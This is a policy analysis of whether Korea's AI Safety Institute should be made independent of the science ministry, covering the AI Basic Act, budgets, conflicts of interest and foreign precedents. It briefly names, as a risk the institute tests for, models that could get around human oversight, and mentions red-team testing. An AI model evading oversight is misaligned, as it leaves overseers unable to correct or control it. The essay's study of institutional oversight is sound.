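# Should Korea's AI Safety Institute be independent of the ministry that promotes AI?

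## The institute, its legal basis and the ministry above it

Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government research body that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tests AI models for them. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, as a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. ETRI comes under the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry). The ministry funds Korean AI development, leads the planning for the industry's growth and, since January 2026, has enforced the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI. The dispute over the institute's independence is about whether it can properly look for faults in AI models under a ministry that wants Korean models to succeed.

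Britain, the United States and Japan already had AI safety institutes when Korea decided to found one, according to a September 2024 report by 유, 노 and colleagues for the Software Policy & Research Institute, a Korean policy body. The Seoul Statement of Intent, which governments adopted at a summit in May 2024, describes the usual work of such institutes as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance", as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI. That list does not include licensing models or punishing companies.

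The testing is mostly safety evaluation, which means running a model to find out what dangerous things it can do and whether its safeguards hold. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks the institute thinks the state should manage, including models that could help someone produce chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight.

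### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

The Korean government made its plan for an institute official at the AI Seoul Summit, which it hosted with Britain in May 2024. By 23 May, Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, had said that the institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Lee presented the institute as a response to anxiety about the systems that companies such as OpenAI and Google were building.

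Officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, and advisory and preparatory committees worked out the functions and operating plan of the Korean one. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* describes this process and mentions no rival to ETRI. On 18 October the ministry presented the plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, which includes the prime minister, other ministers and private members. The institute would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and would start with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan. It would aim to improve scientific understanding of AI safety, improve safety policy, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. At the same meeting the committee approved a three-year plan to build up the cloud-computing industry.

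On 12 November the ministry announced the first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University who had led an international AI ethics association. Kim's three-year term ends on 11 November 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*, 2024).

At the opening two weeks later, 24 organisations signed an agreement to work with the institute on research, policy and evaluation. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* lists the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and several leading universities among the signatories. So some of the companies whose models the institute might want to test were its partners from the first day. Kim said at the ceremony that the institute would support Korean companies and would not act as a regulator.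 Kim also told reporters about talks with European officials on ways for Korean firms to win regulatory exemptions in the European market, which is more like a trade official's work than an evaluator's.

### What Article 12 provides

The institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed its legal basis, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the institute operated for nearly fourteen months before any article of the Act was in force.

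Article 12 now fills that gap. It is in the Act's second chapter, with the articles on the national AI master plan, the presidential AI council (the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which sets AI strategy across ministries) and an AI policy centre. Companies' safety duties are in the fourth chapter. When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute under the law's "promotion system" (추진체계). The Korean term means the arrangements for carrying out a policy, so the label is weak evidence that the institute is part of industrial policy.

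According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, the science minister "may establish" the institute under the article so that specialists can carry out the work of ensuring AI safety. The article defines AI safety as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the potential risks of AI while maintaining the basis for trust in an AI society.

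As worded in the Vietnamese summary, Article 12 uses "may" rather than "must", so a minister could close the institute without breaching any duty in the article and without a vote in the National Assembly. Some accounts do not make this clear. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, says only that Article 12 establishes the institute under the ministry.

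Six tasks follow:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on safety policy
- research on standards and methods for assessing safety
- research on safety technology and its standardisation
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for the safe operation of AI systems

The third task covers the study of how to assess AI, but it does not explicitly tell the institute to assess a particular company's model. ITIF, which wants the article to authorise tests of models already in use, apparently reads the present text the same way. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the role more loosely, with the institute overseeing "safety and trust-related assessments". In practice the institute treats evaluation as one of its main tasks, and the sixth item is broad enough to cover a test that a developer agrees to, but not clearly one that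 the developer does not want.

The article also permits, but does not require, the government to fund the institute's operation and projects. It sets no amount and creates no separate fund.

The enforcement decree, the set of detailed rules under the Act, governs how the institute operates. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the decree, and its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the operation of the safety institute, the policy centre and an agency to support regional AI clusters. The government can amend the decree without going back to the legislature, so this is the quickest way to add or remove protection for the institute.

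The Vietnamese portal's summary of Article 12 does not include several things one would look for in an independent evaluator. It mentions no separate legal personality for the institute and no power to demand models, or documents about them, from developers. It also mentions no guarantee of independence, no protection for the director against dismissal and no right for the institute to publish its findings. The Act does contain compulsory powers, but Article 40 gives them to the ministry.

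The legislature has since amended the Act, with no reported effect on the institute. The larger amendment passed on 30 December 2025. Part of it took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026 and the rest was due to follow on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note by a Seoul law firm. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, lists its changes as a stronger presidential council, priority for AI products in public purchasing, a fund for start-ups, help for people who have trouble using AI, and a basis for founding an "AI institute". This "AI institute" is a different body from the AI Safety Institute. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) table of contents for the amended Act puts the new research institutes in Articles 22-2 and 22-3, in the chapter on developing technology and industry. Article 12 is still headed "AI Safety Institute",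 as it was in the contents list of the original Act (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025).

A further amendment in October 2026 requires public projects that build training data for AI to connect that data to a shared platform, AI Hub, as 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. As these accounts describe them, both amendments add to the parts of the Act that promote AI.

### From the minister's desk to the institute's

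ETRI and the research council that oversees government-funded science institutes sit between the minister and the director of the institute. They are governed by a separate statute, which the science ministry also administers. According to the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2023), the statute has articles on the institutes' status as corporate entities, their operating funds and how their presidents take and lose office, as well as one titled "Guarantee of Autonomous Management".

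ETRI is therefore a legal body in its own right, with some statutory protection from ministerial interference in its management. But the AI Safety Institute is a unit within ETRI, and this protection does not stop ETRI's management from directing it. The protection could even work against the institute if ETRI's own projects competed with the institute's for staff or money.

It is less clear than it should be who appoints the director. The ministry announced Kim's appointment, and The Asia Business Daily reported the length of the term but not who made the decision. It could have been the minister, or ETRI's president with the minister's approval. The question will come up again by November 2027, when Kim's term ends in the middle of a national plan to make Korea a leading AI power.

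ETRI runs hiring for the Korea AI Safety Institute. The institute advertises for people with experience in testing language models and attacking their safeguards, but its *AISI Career* page sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

In the accounts of Article 12, the institute has no right to publish a test result, and the ministry has no express right to withhold one. Under Article 42, as ITIF summarises it, anyone who leaks a company's confidential information obtained through duties under the Act faces a fine, capped at 30 million won (about $21,000), or a prison term of at most three years. This rule presumably covers the institute's staff. It is a reasonable protection for developers who hand over an unreleased model, but it also gives a cautious manager a respectable reason to withhold an awkward finding. A rule on publication would have to specify whether the director, ETRI or the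 ministry settles disagreements about releasing such a finding.

One line of work bypasses this chain. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* describes work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the national AI committee, as the presidential council was then called. This gives the institute an audience outside the ministry, which is some help when it has bad news to deliver, but it does not provide a budget or a protected post.

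### One ministry, two jobs

The first article of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* defines the Act's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity and improving the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Later articles give the science ministry the main tools for both protecting people and strengthening competitiveness.

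Under Article 6, the minister draws up a master plan every three years to advance AI technology and industry, with the approval of the presidential council. The current plan, for 2026 to 2028, is 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which the council and the ministry issued together. Its stated goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, "regulatory innovation" and securing AI models.

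In the last of these areas, the ministry comes closest to being a developer itself. Since June 2025 it has run the national model project to fund Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. If the institute tests a model funded by the project and finds it dangerous, the finding also reflects badly on the ministry's spending.

The government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won for 2026, according to ITIF. The Act lets the government support research and data centres, and it makes the ministry responsible for policy on training data. The ministry bought 13,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, for about 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, an entry in a database of national AI policies. Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao host them. Naver and Kakao are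 also founding partners of the institute, so the same companies host the ministry's chips and collaborate with the institute on safety work.

The ministry also distributes GPUs. In spring 2026 the government chose 52 public AI projects to share 2,832 of them, according to Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026). The ministry checks each project's use every month and can take GPUs back. A developer that depends on public computing power therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the ministry. It could be quicker to give the institute access if the ministry asks, but it could also be that nobody involved wants to hear that a flagship model has failed.

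The ministry also oversees AI companies. Under Article 32, companies that operate very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of total training computation, ten times the European Union's threshold. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate a suspected breach, inspect a company on site, compel it to hand over data and order it to correct violations. The law firm Cooley adds that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

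The institute has none of these powers. Companies send their safety reports to the ministry, and none of these accounts of the Act mentions a right for the institute to see them. To compare a developer's own risk assessment with a test of the model, the institute depends on the ministry to share the assessment.

The penalties are light. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won, and according to ITIF it applies them to three failings: not telling users that they are dealing with AI, not appointing a representative in Korea where a foreign company must have one, and disobeying a corrective order. Neglecting the safety duties in Article 32 is not among them, so a company that did so would face a fine only if the ministry found the breach and ordered a correction, and the company then disobeyed. The safety duties therefore have force only if the ministry is willing to act.

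When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, it said it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's position among the top three AI powers. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, so that companies could prepare. That grace period was still running in early December 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, argues for a phased timetable with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period, and leaves open whether the ministry will start fining companies after January 2027.

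## The case for separating the institute from the ministry

On 28 September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party, called for amending the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its personnel. Lee sits on the National Assembly committee that oversees the science ministry. Lee argues that the institute's place inside ETRI limits its ability to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently, according to 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. Lee wants the change as part of a national security system against AI threats that have already appeared.

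Lee's statement is mostly about capacity, and it came with figures on the institute's small staff and budget. Its structural complaint is about ETRI rather than the ministry. Leaving ETRI would not necessarily make the institute independent of the ministry, since it could become a separate legal body and still receive all its money from the ministry that funds Korean models.

Lee is familiar with the Act, because one of the 19 bills that the Assembly merged into it was Lee's, according to Shin & Kim. But the September statement, as 김 reports it, includes no draft wording and does not specify who would appoint the director or who would decide whether to publish a test result.

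*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists nine bills to amend the Act filed between 22 June and 3 August. Those it describes cover subjects such as AI agents, training data, labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI to manage workers, and none would change the institute's status. But one would make the institute's independence matter more. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Someone would have to test models to decide which ones qualify, and designation could be a serious burden for a Korean developer.

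Lee raised the institute again on 20 October, at a hearing in the Assembly's annual audit of ministries and public bodies. Lee said that promotion and safety matter equally and asked for more evaluators, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*. 정's account includes no demand for legal independence and no answer from the ministry about the institute.

### Critics of the ministry

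Other critics object to the ministry's priorities or to the Act, without addressing the institute's status. At the audit of 6 October, Lee Ju-hee, also of the Democratic Party, accused the ministry of pressing only the accelerator, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry's spending plans for 2027, which Lee Ju-hee had obtained, set aside 6.149 trillion won for models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1.

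A single purchase of GPU servers for 3.85 trillion won accounts for much of the headline ratio. Without that purchase, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, and the safety budget is due to grow by 36%. The figures are good evidence of what the ministry cares about most, but they don't show that anyone has pressured the institute over a test.

In the 15 October column, 정 complains more broadly that the ministry has become absorbed in AI and treats safety as an afterthought. But 정 wants the ministry to balance the two better, which it could do with the institute still inside ETRI. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, reads the Act as a mixture of European rights protection and American industrial policy that leans somewhat toward industry. ITIF dislikes the mixture for the opposite reason, fearing that badly designed regulation will undermine the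 Act's useful measures for industry.

The Assembly could address objections to the ministry as an enforcer by moving the ministry's Article 40 powers elsewhere and leaving the institute at ETRI. Lee Jeong-heon's proposal would instead move the institute and leave those powers with the ministry.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, denies that Korea must choose between speed and safety. He wrote on social media on 16 September that Korea must not slow down but needs brakes that work. The ministry promised safety measures for December and set up a working group with the private sector to draft a national AI safety master plan. Even that plan is meant to help make Korea one of the top three AI powers, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026).

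### How the ministry's interests could affect a test

The argument for separation is that the ministry is judged by the success of Korean AI and also controls the institute's money and senior posts. The institute's staff therefore have something to lose if they find a serious fault in a Korean model, which gives outsiders reason to doubt them when they find none.

There is plenty of evidence that the ministry's reputation depends on how well Korean AI does. At the 6 October audit, Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party complained that the national model project had achieved too little given its publicity. Bae answered that the project's second round of evaluation had strengthened Korea's position as third in the world, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*. So the Assembly also judges the ministry by how well the models do.

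Bae has a more personal stake in the next project, a plan to build a "frontier" model that could compete with the world's best. He told the same audit that the project was his idea, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. It would combine about 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion won from private investors. On 23 October Bae said that the project's failure could significantly harm the economy and that the government had to make it succeed, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

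The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the national model project. It dropped the idea because each company would have received more than 10,000 GPUs, about ten times what the existing project provides, and the ministry expected accusations of favouritism. It now plans to hold an open call and to buy equity instead of giving grants, though the form of the investment is still undecided. If the state ends up owning part of a developer, a bad test result from the institute could reduce the value of the state's own shares, which is a stronger conflict of interest than a grant creates.

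The ministry also clearly controls the money, since the safety budget is part of its own spending plan. Whether it controls appointments is less certain, because there is no record of who formally chose the director.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that this arrangement gives the institute a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Lee's statement cites no case in which the ministry or ETRI stopped a test, softened a result or punished a researcher. That offers little reassurance, because a manager who expects trouble can pick an easier test, or schedule it for after the launch, without any instruction from above and without leaving a record. That also makes the claim hard to prove, so for now it is a reasonable inference from incentives.

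Outsiders can doubt the institute's results without proof that the ministry interfered. Suppose the institute tests a model that the ministry paid for and finds it safe. A foreign regulator or a bank thinking of using the model cannot easily tell whether the ministry's interests influenced the result. This also hurts the developer, because its good result is worth less. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told 김 that safety institutes are increasingly treated as "objective" state bodies in international discussions of AI rules. If Kim is right, the institute's usefulness abroad depends on a reputation for objectivity that its present position does not help. Still, these accounts contain no example of a foreign government or company rejecting a Korean result for this reason.

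### Nuclear safety and data protection

Korea has already moved two kinds of oversight out of ministries with other interests, and nuclear safety is the closer parallel to AI safety. In 1981 the state set up a nuclear safety centre attached to its atomic energy research institute, much as the AI Safety Institute is attached to ETRI. In 1990 the centre became a separate corporation, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, but it still worked under the science ministry of the time, which also promoted nuclear research.

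That arrangement lasted until the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The Assembly then created the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which reported to the president and took over regulation from the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology that October. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety also moved from the ministry to the commission. Korea had tried the arrangement closest to Lee's proposal, a separate technical body under a ministry that promotes the technology, for about two decades before deciding it was not enough.

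The new commission's independence was not secure. In 2013 an incoming government planned to put it under a new science ministry. Opponents objected that this would undo the reform, and the parties agreed to place the commission under the prime minister instead, with a chair of lower rank than before. The commission is still a separate agency, and the same Assembly committee audits both it and the science ministry (안 and 서, 2026, *[2026 국감] 독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"(종합)*).

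Separation also did little at first to stop the industry from hiding problems. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all electrical power for 12 minutes, and its operator kept the incident from the commission for about a month. Environmental groups complained that some commissioners had ties to the nuclear industry. An independent AI institute would have both problems, because developers would still know far more about their models than it did, and many of the best candidates for its jobs would come from those developers.

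In data protection, the pressure for an independent regulator came from abroad. Korea set up a Personal Information Protection Commission in 2011, but the interior ministry and the communications regulator held most of the enforcement powers. The European Union allows personal data to flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and it expects them to have an independent supervisor. In January 2020 the Assembly passed amendments that moved the powers to the commission and made it an agency under the prime minister from that August. The EU recognized Korea's protection as adequate in December 2021.

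This is the best Korean evidence that outsiders care about independence, and that industry can gain from it. Korea faces no comparable pressure on AI yet. The example could become relevant if European officials agreed to accept Korean test results, which would make Kim's early talks about exemptions for Korean firms very valuable.

The Assembly's 2020 package made the supervisor more independent but also loosened some of the rules, and privacy groups were unhappy with it. It let companies use pseudonymised data, which has had direct identifiers removed, without consent for purposes including scientific research. Critics feared that "research" would cover ordinary commercial work. The financial regulator also kept its oversight of much credit data.

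Both reforms transferred the power to inspect and punish, which the AI Safety Institute does not have, so they are better precedents for transferring the ministry's Article 40 powers than for moving the institute alone.

### Possible forms of a separate institute

Lee's wording on "legal independence" best fits a separate corporation, but it also allows an independent commission or a body under the prime minister or the presidential AI council. The table gives the most likely arrangement under each option, though the law would have to settle the details.

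| Form | Appointment of the director | Budget | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate corporation under the science ministry | The minister, or a board that the ministry influences | A separate line in the ministry's budget request | The director, if the law says so |
| Body under the prime minister | The prime minister | Outside the ministry's request | The director or the prime minister's office |
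| Body under the presidential AI council | The president or the council | Outside the ministry's request | The director or the council |
| Independent commission | The president names members for fixed terms, some perhaps on the Assembly's nomination | The commission's own request | The commission |

Making the institute a separate corporation would solve the problems that come from being part of ETRI. It could set its own pay, if the government's rules for public bodies allowed it, and would no longer compete with ETRI's projects for staff. But the ministry would still control its funding. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish would do more to limit the influence this gives the ministry than separate legal status would, and the Assembly could add both to Article 12 without moving the institute out of ETRI.

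Moving the institute to the presidential council would not remove the conflict of interest. The council stands above the ministries, but it has the same ambitions as the science ministry, with which it issued the national AI plan. At a seminar on 1 October, the council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, rejected calls to slow AI development and proposed building Korea's own frontier models while strengthening verification and control. In November the council assigned one of its new task forces to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips and get services based on them into use. The prime minister's office is a better candidate because it does not run the model projects, though any prime minister will want them to succeed.

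A commission offers the strongest protection, but it makes little sense for a small research body with no powers over companies. It would be worth creating if the Assembly also gave it the ministry's enforcement powers, as it did in the nuclear and data cases.

All of these bodies would still have to go through the government's budget process. The science ministry asked for money for 2027 to run a centre for managing software vulnerabilities, but the government left it out of its budget proposal. 안 and 서 report that Bae blamed tight finances. Bae is also a deputy prime minister, and a small independent institute would have to seek money through the same process without a deputy prime minister to argue for it.

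### Amending Article 12

The Korean precedents do not support the objection that a new body takes years to set up, though defenders of the present arrangement can also object that it needs a new law. The nuclear commission opened about seven months after Fukushima. The stronger data commission began work about seven months after the Assembly's vote, although the data bills had by then been waiting for more than a year. Both took over existing staff, as a separate AI institute would.

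Lee's proposal doesn't need a new law either. On 6 November 2026 the presidential AI council adopted a framework for AI legislation, under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or adjust the rules made under those laws, before proposing a new one. Lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, and the council wanted to stop them from overlapping (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The framework's four principles are to legislate around the AI Basic Act, fill the gap in defence and security law, make rules more predictable for business, and respond at once when AI causes harm (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

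A change to Article 12 fits this framework well, and more easily than a commission with its own founding law would. Defence and national security are an exception, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them and the council prefers a separate law there. The security system Lee has talked about might suit such a law, but an institute founded under a security law could find it harder to publish its results.

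The framework gives less support to a right to test models that developers would rather not hand over. On business regulation, the council wants ministries to clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. It allows for quick legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle, so a serious incident might lead to a law requiring access. Without one, the institute is more likely to get independence than compulsory access.

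The framework guides ministries but does not stop lawmakers from filing bills. The Assembly has also amended the Act to change its institutions before, in December 2025. But the government had already announced those changes (MLex, 2025), so the Assembly was doing what the government wanted, whereas Lee's amendment would take something away from a ministry.

The opposition may not push for separation either. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, who sponsored one of the original bills, wants the Assembly to revise the Act at least once a year, which would give Lee regular chances to make the change. But Ahn also thinks the Act should do more to promote industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026). MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes a forum that the ministry has opened for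 industry, academics and civil society to discuss changes to the Act. Supporters of separation can use it, but they would be asking the ministry to give up part of its own authority.

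## The case for keeping the institute under the ministry

One argument for keeping the institute under the ministry is that the institute has little power over companies. Kim Myuhng-joo promised at its opening that it would not act as a regulator, and said in an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026 that it neither permits nor stops releases. According to Kim, the institute assesses a model's risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release the model or restrict a dangerous function.

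Independence matters most for bodies whose decisions can directly harm someone. A regulator that can take a company's product off the market needs protection from a minister who favours one of its competitors. A laboratory's report does less harm until someone acts on it, and a developer who thinks the result is wrong can repeat the test. On this view, the main concern is the ministry's enforcement powers, and the institute can stay under the ministry.

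Britain took the same view when it founded the first state institute for advanced AI safety. That institute "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for release decisions, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its tests also do not certify any system as safe.

A laboratory may also find it easier to obtain unreleased models, which developers lend voluntarily, because a company risks less by showing a model to researchers than to an enforcer. In Korea, however, this point counts against the present arrangement, because the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) discuss a new institute that is starting out inside two agencies with enforcement powers, and warn that developers may hold back confidential information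 if either agency could use it to seek action against them. A developer talking to the Korean institute has a similar reason to be careful, even if the fines are small and the ministry is not yet imposing them.

For Germany, Pralle and colleagues suggest letting the institute pass on general findings about risk, but not confidential information about a particular developer. Korea could adopt that rule without moving its institute.

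The more basic reply to Kim is that people have to believe the evidence. National statistics offices don't ban anything either, but many countries protect their statisticians from ministers, because an unemployment figure is of little use if people suspect the government chose it. *AI Security Institute* (2025), which the German think tank Kira entered in the parliamentary lobbying register, calls for an independent scientific institute that is not a regulator.

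The institute may not stay this weak if the Assembly passes something like Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models. Britain is having a similar debate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British rules. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the British institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Each new power would make it harder to argue that the institute needs no independence because it is only a laboratory.

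### Tests that other countries accept

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, defends having the ministry both promote AI and oversee its safety on the grounds that Korea is still catching up. In the September post about brakes, Bae wrote that slowing down is a different matter for a country in that position than for a leading one. According to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, Bae stressed "responsibility for speed" (속도책임) over control of speed. 박 takes this to mean making AI safe and reliable enough to justify the pace of development. On that reading, the ministry would need a safety institute because it intends to move fast.

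British ministers have made much the same argument. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute*, that none of the government's plans for AI growth were possible unless it could reduce the risks. The Commons committee also concluded that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it.

Kim makes a more concrete version of this argument, aimed at exporters. The goal is for other countries to recognise the results of Korean tests, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. The institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of major countries, and Kim told ZDNet Korea that domestic tests must not become another burden on companies. Kim had already expressed hope at the opening that the AI Basic Act would be compatible with the European Union's AI Act, according to the Asia Business Daily.

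Some of the institute's other work fits this aim. Its *Vision & Mission* page, published under the name AI Safety Research Institute, lists safety consulting for Korean companies. Kim has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where those companies could share hardware and evaluation tools.

The best argument for keeping promotion and safety together is that it gives the ministry a selfish reason to want strict tests. A lenient test wouldn't help exporters if foreign buyers and regulators ignored it. But this incentive only works if they can tell a strict test from a lenient one. If they can't, the ministry gains most from tests that look strict and that Korean models pass.

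Mutual recognition of results is still an aim. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together, which falls well short of accepting each other's results. Kim said in October 2025 that cooperation in the international network of institutes remained strong despite changes in American policy (Yoo, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, 2025). That same month, Japan's institute and the American developer Anthropic agreed to exchange evaluation methods and support work on common international standards (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). Shared methods would make recognition easier, but nobody is obliged to trust a laboratory because it uses them.

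Language is another obstacle to mutual recognition. Kim points out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, which is a good reason for Korea to run its own tests and for a German regulator to want tests in German. Mutual recognition therefore looks more promising for dangers that depend less on language, such as help with cyberattacks, than for harmful answers in conversation.

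Established practice in other kinds of testing suggests that foreign governments need not insist on a separate institute. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, allows a laboratory to be a defined part of a larger legal entity, as the institute is part of ETRI. But the laboratory has to identify threats to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, management and finances, and show how it removes or reduces them. The institute could try to meet such a standard from inside ETRI, but to do so convincingly, it would have to explain publicly how it handles tests of models that the ministry has funded.

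### One minister responsible for both

Keeping the institute under the ministry also shortens the path from a finding to a decision. Wählisch (2026) warns in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute without a formal route from evaluation to action could produce impressive research that changes nothing. In Korea, a warning would most obviously go to the science ministry, which can order a company to correct a violation. If the institute moved to another part of government, it would have to persuade the ministry that had just lost control of it to act.

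Being close to the ministry does not give the institute a formal route for its findings, though, and nothing in Article 12's list of tasks obliges the ministry to respond to them. The German remedy for developers' fears, which is to let the institute pass on only general findings, would also prevent the ministry from learning which model is dangerous. The ministry would need to know that in an emergency. An exception for serious and immediate dangers could solve this problem if developers knew about it before they handed over a model.

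The ministry's influence may also help the institute abroad. Kim says that the institute needs diplomacy and rules as well as technical skill to secure model access, because companies do not invite it to test their models merely because it wants to. The institute's safety agreement with OpenAI, signed on 17 June 2026, built on an agreement between OpenAI and the ministry from the previous October (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). The next day the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic covering safety evaluation in Korean and adversarial testing of AI agents (박, 2026, *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*). The sequence suggests that the ministry helps the institute establish relationships with AI companies, but a separate institute could still ask the ministry for introductions.

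ITIF, a frequent critic of AI regulation, gives the case for coherence some outside support in its September 2025 analysis of the Act. It thinks that flaws in strategy, promotion or regulation weaken the other two. It approves of a single national plan and central control over spending, which keep the government from scattering its resources. Its complaints are about the regulatory duties: compulsory labels on AI-generated content, extra obligations for models trained with a lot of computing power, and long self-assessments.

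ITIF's argument supports having one plan more than it supports putting one ministry in charge. ITIF praises the presidential AI council as a central body, but would remove its power to dictate changes in regulation. It wants the health ministry to handle medical AI and the financial regulator to handle trading algorithms, because each knows its own field.

ITIF proposes a much larger role for the institute. It wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test systems already in use in high-impact fields, track failures and publish what it finds. These tests would replace the computing threshold as the basis for oversight, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the harm it does in a hospital or a bank. ITIF calls the institute "the right body" for the work and does not propose separating it from the ministry.

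ITIF argues for a stronger institute without calling for a separate one, but its argument is about what oversight should measure, so its silence is only a weak argument against separation. Its proposal would make the conflict of interest harder to avoid, because an institute that regularly published the failures of deployed systems would eventually have to publish something about a model the ministry had funded. The proposal also would not provide the access Kim most wants, which is to models before their release.

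### Where other governments put their institutes

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that it is normal. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States set up its institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. All three rely on government money, and their parent ministries want their country's technology companies to succeed.

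Japan is the closest parallel, because its economy ministry also helps pay for the computing power that Japanese developers use to train foundation models. Britain's conflict of interest is milder, because many of the leading models its institute tests come from American companies and the department did not pay for them.

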